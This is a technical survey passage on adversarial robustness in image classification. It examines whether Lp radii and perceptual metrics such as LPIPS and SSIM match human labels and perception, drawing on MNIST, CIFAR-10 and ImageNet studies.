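Networks can ignore relevant content even without training to resist perturbations. In the 2018 work that introduced invariance examples, Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that discards no information. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values, and running it backwards recovers the picture exactly. The first 1,000 numbers are scores for the 1,000 categories, and the classifier ignores the rest when it chooses a label. Its error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of standard networks at the time.

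They took the 1,000 scores from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to choose the label but not to account for everything relevant in the picture.

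Those pictures could lie at any distance from the originals, so they do not help researchers choose a radius. To choose one, researchers need to know whether people's labels change inside the balls already in use, and whether robust training makes networks keep the original label when that happens.

### Digits that turn into other digits

Tramèr and colleagues studied this on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at large radii. Their automated method starts from a test digit, such as an 8. It slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training digits of other classes, then finds the one closest to the 8.

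For the L0 norm, the method then marks the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range and groups them into clusters. It tries every combination of clusters, and a generative model picks the result that looks most like a real digit of the new class. This stage halves the number of changed pixels by discarding changes that do not help, such as a thicker stroke elsewhere. For the L-infinity norm, the method moves each pixel towards its value in the other digit, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

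Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same digit, and it differed from the original.

| Limit on the change | How the images were made | Images with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 of 784 pixels on average | Automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
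| L-infinity 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of people agreed on each of the other two.

Two figures in the table, 55% and 21%, are probably too high for the 70% threshold. For the L0 images, the paper reports 55 new labels, 34 original labels and 18 images without a consensus, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 images. The 2019 version by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 new labels, which makes the total 100, and only 14 new labels for the automated images at 0.3. The higher figures look like counts of images where the most common answer was a new digit, whether or not 70% agreed. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that labels change at these radii.

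The researchers then asked how often different networks gave the new human label on the images where people had switched.

| Network | L0 images | L-infinity 0.3 images | L-infinity 0.4 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 radius 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust design that rounds pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

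The middle column uses about 21 images, so the gap between 33% and 0% is seven images. The L0 column is more reliable because it uses about 55. The 2019 version also reports that its undefended network matched people on none of the automated images at 0.3, so the choice of undefended network can matter as much as the robust training.

Comparing networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4 gives better evidence that robust training is responsible. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Agreement also fell beyond the training radius, where the training gave little robustness. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it made more invariance errors there than an undefended network.

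*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with another network, using the handmade digits and human labels from the original study. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9% and lowered agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%. Because the labels were reused, the study confirms the effect on networks but adds no evidence about how people judge those images.

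The researchers also tried to fix the problem by adding automatically generated images to ordinary adversarial training. Ten people first relabelled 500 of these images because the algorithm's labels were unreliable. The resulting network had 79.0% robust accuracy and agreed with people on 71.0% of the handmade digits. This was a better compromise than adversarial training alone, but the undefended network agreed with people more often, on 80.0% of the digits.

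### A correct proof with a false premise

Some networks come with a certificate, a proof based on limits on the network's scores that hold for every picture in the ball. If the correct category must have the highest score within those limits, no attack inside the ball can succeed. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4.

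Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automated images at that radius. It gave the original label to 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63% (their introduction says 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 handmade images. A network that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these results, because people read a new digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

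The proof correctly shows that, for 87% of the test digits, the network gives the original label to every image inside the ball. But this figure measures "accuracy" under attack only if the original label is still the right answer for all of those images. At a radius of 0.4, a person with an image editor can change the right answer for most digits while staying inside the ball.

### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the problem

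A network that ignores such changes can still classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, because MNIST does not contain the pictures it would misclassify. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding loses almost nothing on MNIST and makes the classifier immune to most changes smaller than 0.5. But faint grey strokes can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, and rounding erases them.

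Tramèr and colleagues call the features behind such behaviour overly robust. In their toy model, the label is +1 or −1, and people judge it by a feature x₁ equal to half the label, so any change larger than 0.5 can reverse the human label. Another feature, x₂, is always +1 or −1. It matches the label only about half the time in the world at large, but, say, 99% of the time in the tidied dataset. At a radius of 0.99, an attacker can always reverse the human label but can never reverse the sign of x₂, so a classifier that uses only x₂ has 99% robust accuracy.

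A real counterpart in MNIST may be the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well there and survives changes of 0.4. Like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found, such features predict labels in the dataset without matching what people look for, but they persist even when a perturbation changes what people see. Rotating and shifting the digits during training reduced the invariance errors, as one would expect if it breaks some of these accidental patterns, but networks trained at large radii still made more of these errors than an undefended network.

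The gaps in a dataset also weaken a common argument that the usual radii are safe. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between differently labelled pictures in four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Except for a handful of faulty images, all were more than twice the usual radius apart. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets the radius at half the smallest distance between pictures of different classes, so the balls around differently labelled pictures never overlap. A classifier can then, in principle, be accurate on the dataset and constant inside every ball.

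This argument does not guarantee that people will agree with that classifier, because they can also label pictures that lie between those in the dataset. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest L-infinity distance of 0.88 between classes in a set of 10,000 MNIST digits, so the rule would allow a radius of 0.44. The closer pair in Goodfellow's lecture would reduce it to 0.38. But at 0.3, people already see a new digit in a quarter of the handmade images.

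### Photographs at larger radii

A radius of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results do not show that the usual tests on photographs are flawed. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested perturbations closer to that usual size in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They recruited 399 people online and showed three groups different versions of the same images. One group saw the originals, another saw the results of an attack on a robust network, and the third saw images with changes of similar size that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the network.

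The researchers edited the misleading digits by hand. For the photographs, they used a formula for visual similarity to steer the ordinary attack towards pictures that resembled the original and the misleading attack away from them. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Dataset and size of change | Originals | Ordinary attack | Built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
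| CIFAR-10, L2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance 0.1 (about 25/255) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns show why checking that a few attacked pictures kept their labels is not enough. The same ball can contain one picture that people label correctly and another that they do not, and the result depends on which one the search finds.

The low scores for photographs and digits probably mean different things. People were confident about the misleading digits, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale, so most of those images had clearly become other digits. Their confidence in the misleading L-infinity photographs averaged only 3.04. Participants had to choose one of ten categories, and many of these photographs may not have fit any of them. A model that keeps the old label on an unreadable picture has not made an invariance error, but a test that requires the old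 label is still unfair.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, used a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where they judged that some attacks leave the object unchanged and others partly turn it into something else. In one comparison, raising the radius of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81% to 65%. They attribute such losses to training labels that conflict with how the picture looks, such as "frog" on a picture that has begun to look like a deer.

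Addepalli and colleagues instead train the network to keep its answer when an attack leaves the object recognisable, and let the answer move part of the way towards the new category when an attack may change the object. In a large network, this raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 56.2% to 58.0%, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered pictures. The improvement suggests that the conflict is real, but they used the network's own prediction in place of human labels during training, and judged which pictures had changed by looking at examples.

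Those examples also suggest that contrast matters. Attacks changed the apparent category of low-contrast photographs at radii where high-contrast ones still looked the same. A pale bird against a pale sky has a smaller ε\*(x) than a black bird against the same sky, so a radius that is safe on average may be too large for the pale bird.

### Photographs at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can alter the human label, contrary to what Addepalli and colleagues assumed. Bartoldson's team examined the 2,629 test pictures on which their record-setting network failed under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each attacked picture and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

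People correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures they were shown, roughly 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered versions. The researchers assumed that people would also correctly label the other 7,371 attacked pictures, which the network had got right. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. The researchers conclude that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels.

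The attack accounts for between six and seven of the nine and a half points that people lost. The rest comes from errors they also made on the unaltered versions, where they got about 11% wrong, or nearly 3% of the whole test set. These pictures were already hard for the network too. Its accuracy without an attack was 93.68%, so it must have misread 632 of the 2,629 before they were altered.

A separate count in the same study produced a similar figure. The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 pictures, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label, for example when a horse had come to look like a dog. The others had become too unclear to recognise.

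The panel was small and not very independent, because all three raters came from the team that built the network. The estimate of human accuracy is also generous, for two reasons. First, nobody checked the 7,371 pictures on which the network's answer stayed the same, and some of those could be invariance examples, where the network's label is counted as correct although people would no longer give it. Second, the attack was designed to mislead the network. An attack designed to mislead people, like the one by Sharif and colleagues, might find more label changes in the same balls.

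The result is also specific to attacks on a very robust network. These attacks tend to add visible parts of another object, so the share of invalid pictures will probably grow as networks become more robust, which makes scores near the top of the leaderboard the hardest to interpret.

### Is 90% a ceiling?

Human accuracy of about 90% matches the level at which the same researchers expect robust accuracy to stop rising. To predict that level, they fitted the loss on attacked pictures to a formula:

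loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D the number of training pictures. As both grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches E, which they estimated at 0.48 for perfectly realistic training pictures. They converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the networks they had trained:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

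A loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8% accuracy. Another formula they tried gives an E of 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8%. On the same line, their best network's accuracy of about 74% corresponds to a loss near 0.69, so the prediction extends well beyond anything they observed.

Bartoldson and colleagues take the match between the two figures as a sign that invalid pictures cause the plateau. That is plausible, but human accuracy does not limit networks in general. The test counts the original label as correct even when people would no longer give it, and a network can learn to keep that label on changed pictures. The certified MNIST network did this, with a guaranteed accuracy of 87% at a radius where people would have scored far lower on the handmade digits. On CIFAR-10, 90% is better understood as an estimate of what a network with human-like judgment would score, so a score well above it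 would be suspect.

The researchers propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark. Without the 727 they found, their network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and average human accuracy rises to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid pictures only among those the network got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. A fair correction would also check the pictures it got right, and would repeat this for each network, because attacks on different networks produce different pictures. The researchers leave open how common invalid pictures are in other benchmarks, including ImageNet at 4/255.

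### Choosing and checking a radius

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to use the ball to compare a model's concept with a human one:

1. Find the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures in the dataset, and reject any radius above half of it. A radius below this limit still needs checking.
2. Try hard to change the human label within the proposed radius. Random noise and attacks on ordinary networks are poor ways to do this. It is better to blend pictures towards the nearest example of another category, to attack the most robust network available, and to edit some pictures by hand. The sample should include low-contrast pictures.
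3. Mix the results with unaltered pictures and show them to people who had no part in making them. Let them answer "none", fix the threshold for agreement in advance, and count new categories separately from pictures that have become unrecognisable.
4. Reduce the radius until label changes are rare compared with the difference between models that the test is meant to detect. If none of 100 altered pictures changes its label, the true rate for pictures made in that way could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 pictures the limit falls to 1%.
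5. When testing a model, collect human labels for a sample of the attacked pictures it passed as well as those it failed, and report how often it agrees with people on both.

On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 fails this check. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 8/255 is small enough to distinguish an ordinary network, which scores near zero, from one that scores 74%, but it is too large to rank two leading networks that differ by one point, because about seven in every hundred pictures may no longer match their labels. Sharif and colleagues suggest a separate radius for each picture, which would better suit the variation in ε\*(x), but they note that a person might have to judge every picture unless there is an automatic way to set the radius.

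## Replacing pixel distance with a perceptual metric

Even with a separate radius for each picture, a pixel norm treats all changes of the same size alike, although people easily see some of them and cannot see others. Many researchers propose replacing the pixel norm with a perceptual metric, a measure of image distance that follows human judgments of similarity. Whether this helps depends on how badly pixel norms fit human vision and whether any available metric fits it better.

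### What people notice

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks. Of these, 27 used pixel norms, and none of those gave evidence that the norms match human perception. Half used them because other papers did.

To test the match, Sen and colleagues took photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat and changed each in ten ways. Eight of the changes followed simple patterns, such as altering one red value, 288 randomly scattered values, a central rectangle or the whole picture. The other two followed perturbations from gradient attacks. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Of 68 people recruited online, 42 passed all the attention checks.

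If human vision followed some Lp norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same Lp distance from it. Sen and colleagues could test this without knowing p. A pattern that changes s values by a levels each has the norm

(s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

Patterns that changed the same number of values became noticeable at different strengths a, although under any Lp norm they should have become noticeable at the same one. On the cat, people noticed 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 levels out of 255, but 288 red values around the eyes at 37. On the panda, they noticed a change to the red values of 288 pixels at 57.5 levels, but a change to all three colours of 96 pixels (also 288 values) at 31. No Lp norm can separate the patterns in either pair, because Lp norms don't depend on where a value sits or which pixel it belongs to.

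*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) appears to reanalyze the same responses. It showed that the usual L-infinity limit of 8 levels excludes some changes that people don't notice and allows some that they do. When a small rectangle in the cat photograph was changed, people noticed nothing until 35 levels, but a standard classifier switched to "lynx" at 20. A test limited to 8 levels would miss this error. On the panda, people noticed one of the gradient attacks at only 4 levels.

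For each measure, they also divided the largest just-noticeable distance among the ten alterations by the smallest. A measure that matched human vision would give a ratio of 1.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
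| Structural similarity | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features, L2 | 512 | 683 | 381 |

Earth mover's distance is the smallest total change that turns one picture's collection of pixel values into the other's, regardless of where those values are in the picture. The last row compares activations in a classifier's final hidden layer. The macaw's L1 figure seems to contain an extra digit, since the L2 and L3 figures imply about 49,600.

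The largest ratios for the norms come from the most extreme patterns. People noticed a change to all 268,203 values of the panda picture at a median of 9.5 levels. For a change to a single red value, the table implies about 34.5 levels among the people who noticed it, and about half never did. The ratio is 9.5/34.5 × 268,203^(1/p), which gives 73,853 for L1, 142.6 for L2 and 17.8 for L3. A higher p gives less weight to the number of changed values. Using a criterion that pooled every trial in which people noticed a change, the 2019 paper found that L3 fit best, though still poorly.

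L2 looks much better in another experiment. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six gradient attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs. In a controlled laboratory, 18 people compared each of the 360 results with its original and rated the change on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The researchers compared the average ratings with three norms and fifteen measures of image fidelity.

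The Most Apparent Distortion measure did best of the 18, with a rank correlation of 0.973. L2 scored 0.958, tying for second with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is L2 distance on a logarithmic scale and so gives the same ranking for pictures of equal size. Structural similarity reached 0.939 and L-infinity only 0.645. Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable, but their results support this much better for L-infinity than for L2.

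The two studies probably disagree because they varied different things. Fezza and colleagues used only gradient attacks, at strengths from invisible to severe, so almost any measure that grows with the amount of noise should do well. Sen and colleagues varied the shape and spread of the change, and found that every measure failed. Their result matters more for a robustness test, because the search can produce a change of any shape that fits inside the ball.

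### How SSIM and LPIPS work

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two pictures window by window. For a small window x in one picture and the matching window y in the other,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] · [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ its standard deviation and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern, and the small constants keep the fractions stable when a window is dark or flat. The score for the whole picture is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1.

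Three changes with the same L2 length, about 8 levels per pixel, can have very different SSIM scores. With the usual constants, brightening a window from an average of 100 to 108 gives an SSIM of 0.997. Adding random noise gives about 0.98 if the window is strongly textured, with a standard deviation of 40, and 0.48 if it is flat. People likewise see noise more easily against a clear sky than in grass.

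The designers of SSIM wrote this formula by hand and did not fit it to human choices. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, contrast such hand-built measures with newer ones that learn from human judgments. The most widely used of the newer ones is learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, which works as follows:

1. Run both pictures through a network trained to classify photographs, usually AlexNet, a design from 2012.
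2. At each layer l and each position (h, w), take the network's list of activations, which has one number per feature, and scale it to length 1. Call the result a.
3. Multiply each feature by a fixed weight, take the squared distance between the two pictures' lists, average over positions and add up the layers.

In symbols, with H and W for a layer's height and width and w for its feature weights,

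LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ wₗ ⊙ (aₗ,ₕ𝓌(x) − aₗ,ₕ𝓌(x′)) ‖²

The weights are learned from a dataset called BAPPS. Each item is a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions, and people chose the version that looked more like the original. The distortions include blur, noise and the output of programs that sharpen, enlarge or colour pictures. A small extra network predicts people's preference from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusts the weights to improve that prediction (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023, *R-LPIPS*).

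On BAPPS, SSIM predicts human judgments about as well as pixel distance (L2) does, and LPIPS does much better. Ghildyal and Liu report scores of 63.2% for L2, 63.1% for SSIM and 69.8% for LPIPS, where a metric earns more credit the more people agree with its choice. On the 12,227 items where everyone chose the same version, L2 agreed with them 79.7% of the time, SSIM 80.8% and LPIPS 92.4%.

### A ball measured in network features

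Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the Lp ball with an LPIPS ball. They leave out the fitted weights and take the square root. If φ(x) is the list of all the scaled activations, with each layer adjusted for its size, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

This version uses no human similarity judgments. An adversarial example is any picture within distance ε of the original that the classifier gets wrong. The set of changes permitted within ε is called the neural perceptual threat model, and it is intended to approximate the set of all changes that people cannot see.

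Searching this ball is harder than searching an Lp ball because its shape depends on the network. A small step δ changes the features by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of rates at which the features respond to each pixel value. Among steps that change the features by a given length, the one that raises the loss fastest points along

(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L

This is the gradient, rescaled so that the attack changes the picture most where the features respond least. Suppose a picture had only two values, which affected the loss equally, but the features responded ten times as strongly to the first. The attack would then change the second value 100 times as much. If people were more sensitive to the second value than the network was, the picture could change visibly while the LPIPS distance stayed small.

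Their strongest attack replaces the fixed limit with a penalty. It maximises

margin − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where the margin is the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the right one, and adjusts λ until the result lies within the bound. Perceptual adversarial training runs a faster version of this attack at each training step, much as ordinary adversarial training runs PGD.

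"Perceptual Adversarial Robustness" tested LPIPS against human judgment by showing online participants pairs of pictures, one second each with a short blank between them, and asking whether the two were the same or different. The altered pictures came from seven attacks, including the paper's own two, each at three strengths. Average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. L2 distance correlated less well than even LPIPS computed with an untrained network. But the correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts which individual pictures look altered.

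The result is compatible with the poor performance of network features in Sen and colleagues' study, which used only the last hidden layer of the network that its gradient attacks targeted. When people first noticed one of these attacks on the macaw, the features had moved a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red values.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on 100 of the ImageNet categories and attacked them in several ways. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network still classified correctly.

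| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training | Perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| L-infinity | 0.0 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| L2 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 37.7 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| Pixel shifts | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 51.3 |
| Recolouring | 2.4 | 37.5 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| All five attacks | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 32.5 |
| LPIPS attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

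The JPEG attack alters the representation of the picture that image compression uses, and the pixel-shift attack moves pixels slightly without changing their colours. A picture counts towards "All five attacks" only if all five attacks listed above that row fail on it.

Perceptual training included none of these five attacks, yet the resulting network resisted all five on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained against Lp-bounded attacks. Robustness under one norm is a poor guide to robustness against other faint changes. The network trained against L-infinity attacks resisted them on 55.7% of pictures but resisted small pixel shifts on only 4.6%.

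On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained network resisted all four attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 1.0% after L-infinity training and 4.0% after L2 training. Training on whichever of the four attacks was worst each time gave 21.4% and took about four times as long as perceptual training. But the perceptually trained network classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 86.8% after L-infinity training.

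### Attacks on the metric itself

LPIPS uses the same general kind of network as the classifiers it helps to test, so it has adversarial examples too. It can assign a large distance to an invisible change, in which case the ball leaves out pictures it should contain and the test misses some of the classifier's errors. It can also assign a small distance to an obvious change. The ball then contains pictures that people might label differently, and a classifier can fail the test unfairly.

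Ghildyal and Liu looked for invisible changes that LPIPS and other metrics exaggerate. They used the BAPPS items on which everyone agreed, and altered the version that people found more similar until the metric rated it as less similar than the other one. The PGD attack could change each value by about 4 levels out of 255, and another attack could change only one pixel. Their counts give these percentages of correct choices:

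| Metric | Before attack | After PGD | After changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7 | 60.5 | 45.2 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 37.5 | 66.2 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4 | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| LPIPS with VGG, a larger network | 89.8 | 10.5 | 30.8 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 72.4 | 30.6 |

DISTS, another network-based metric, smooths its features and compares them over the whole picture. It resisted PGD better than L2 did, so a network-based metric need not be as fragile as LPIPS. It still made the wrong choice on most items after a single pixel changed. Attacks designed for LPIPS also fooled other metrics, which suggests that those metrics share some of its weaknesses.

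In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the opposite error with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They adjusted a plain grey picture to make its CLIP features as similar as possible to those of a photograph, and the result looked like noise. A ball defined by CLIP features could therefore contain pictures that look nothing like the original.

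### Metrics that resist attack

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained R-LPIPS, a more robust version of LPIPS, by attacking the BAPPS pictures while fitting the weights. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 on one of the two distorted versions of each picture lowered the score of LPIPS from 69.8% to 59.9% and that of R-LPIPS from 69.2% to 62.4%, averaged over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS. The improvement is small, and both scores after attack are probably too high, because Ghildyal and Liu brought LPIPS down to about 20% with roughly half that radius, on items where people's preferences were clearest.

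In another experiment, Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for the changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value (about 13/255) that most increased LPIPS distance. Nearly every test picture ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original, which they treat as visible to people. R-LPIPS assigned small distances to the same changes.

They then used R-LPIPS to set the limit for attacks on two of Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The networks' accuracy was 2.1% and 9.8% under the strongest LPIPS attack, and 0.0% and 0.2% under the R-LPIPS attack. But both attacks used a limit of 0.5, and the two metrics have different scales. If R-LPIPS gives smaller values to the same changes, the same limit allows larger changes. The researchers call the changes invisible based on example pictures, so the comparison still needs a study of which changes people can see to set equivalent limits.

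A mathematical guarantee can do what training under attack does not. Moving a picture by δ changes its L2 distance from any other picture by at most the length of δ, so an attack on L2 can reverse only close choices. A network metric has the same property if its features never separate two pictures by more than their pixel distance:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂

If the distances from the original to the two candidates in a BAPPS item differ by more than ‖δ‖₂, no change of that length to one candidate can reverse the metric's ranking. A change to the original affects both distances, so the gap must exceed 2‖δ‖₂ to guarantee the same ranking. LipSim, a later metric from Ghazanfari's group, uses a network with this kind of limit, trained to imitate an accurate metric called DreamSim. Croce and colleagues report that the guarantee significantly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures.

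A metric that satisfies the inequality can still assign a small distance to obvious changes. A network that gave every picture the same features would satisfy it and put a picture of a cat at distance zero from a picture of a truck. The inequality also means that the metric's ball of radius ε contains the whole L2 ball of radius ε, including any pictures there that people would label differently.

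Croce and colleagues obtained a better compromise by adversarially training the networks behind the metric. In their main method, they attacked a picture and trained the network to give it features close to those the original network gave the unaltered picture. They applied this to CLIP and DINO, a network that learns from pictures without labels or captions. Their metric was the angle between the features of two pictures.

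They tested the results on BAPPS and on NIGHTS, a newer set of human choices between computer-generated pictures that differ in properties such as pose, viewpoint, colour and number of objects. The attack changed each pixel value in the reference picture by at most 4/255. The table gives percentages of correct choices.

| Network | NIGHTS, before | NIGHTS, after attack | BAPPS, before | BAPPS, after attack |
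|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 91.1 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, but here it raised agreement with people on both datasets. None of these networks had learned from human similarity choices. When Croce and colleagues repeated the grey-picture experiment with adversarially trained CLIP, the resulting pictures resembled the target photographs. This fits earlier evidence that adversarial training brings a network's features closer to human vision. But 20.3% on BAPPS is far below the 50% expected from random choice, so an attacker can still control most of the metric's choices between two distorted versions of one patch.

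### Why a fully aligned distance would solve the task

Even a metric that no one could attack might be impossible to build without first solving the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for an aligned distance, which puts every picture closer to all pictures with the same human label than to any other picture.

First, suppose we have an aligned distance. Store one example of each category, and one picture that people would label "none". Take any new picture x, and let y be its human label. The stored example of y has the same label as x, and every other stored example has a different one. Alignment then gives

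dist(x, example of y) < dist(x, any other stored example)

The nearest stored example therefore always has the correct label. With ten pictures and one "none" example, this nearest-neighbour classifier would match people on every possible CIFAR-10 input.

For the other direction, suppose we have a classifier that always gives the human label. We can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Two cats are then at distance 0 and a cat and a truck are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned.

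Anyone who had an aligned distance could thus find the human label of any picture without using a ball to guess it. But the lemma does not apply to a metric that only has to show whether people can tell two pictures apart. Such a metric could give 0 to indistinguishable pairs and 1 to all others. Two different photographs of cats would then be as far apart as a cat and a truck, so the metric is not aligned. A nearest-neighbour classifier based on it could label only pictures that look identical to a stored example. A perfect classifier would not provide this metric either, because it gives the same label to two cats that look nothing alike.

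A visibility metric may still be hard to build because, as Sen and colleagues point out, modelling human vision is an open problem. But a fair test only requires that people can't tell two pictures apart whenever the distance between them is below the threshold. If some invisible changes lie above the threshold, the test misses them but is still fair. L-infinity with a radius of 1/255 comes close to meeting this requirement, although it leaves out nearly all the other changes that people ignore.

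### Visibility, similarity and category

Perceptual metrics are hard to compare partly because "perceptual" can refer to whether a change is visible, how similar two pictures look overall, or whether they show the same category. These can come apart:

| Original and second picture | Visible change? | Similar overall? | Same category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, and the same photograph with very faint noise | No | Yes | Yes |
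| A cat, and the same photograph with a green tint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cat, and another cat in a different pose and place | Yes | No | Yes |
| An 8, and the same digit with strokes erased to make a 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

Sen et al. and Laidlaw et al. measured how visible image changes were to people, while the BAPPS and NIGHTS datasets record people's judgments of overall similarity. None of these experiments asked people what category a picture showed. The standard version of LPIPS is trained on similarity judgments, and the main evidence for using it in robustness tests concerns visibility. Using LPIPS to test a classifier, however, means assuming that images a small distance apart belong to the same category.

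A human concept is a set of pictures that people give the same label, so a test of concepts has to check whether people would still give a picture the same label after a change. Near clear examples, the test can check whether the change is visible instead. People would keep the same label after a change they can't see, so a model that changes its answer disagrees with them. But a test limited to invisible changes can't find disagreements about visible ones.

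Overall similarity is a poor guide to whether two pictures belong to the same category. The altered 8 resembles the original far more than one cat photograph resembles another, yet only the 8 has changed category. Once an LPIPS bound is large enough to allow visible changes, researchers need to check human labels, just as they do with a pixel radius. Laidlaw and colleagues asked participants whether two pictures looked the same, but not what the pictures showed. Their network's 2.4% accuracy under the LPIPS attack is strong evidence of a mismatch between its concepts and human ones where people saw no difference. For the pictures that did look different, someone would still have to ask people to label them.

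## Large changes that keep the category: colour, rotation, texture and pose

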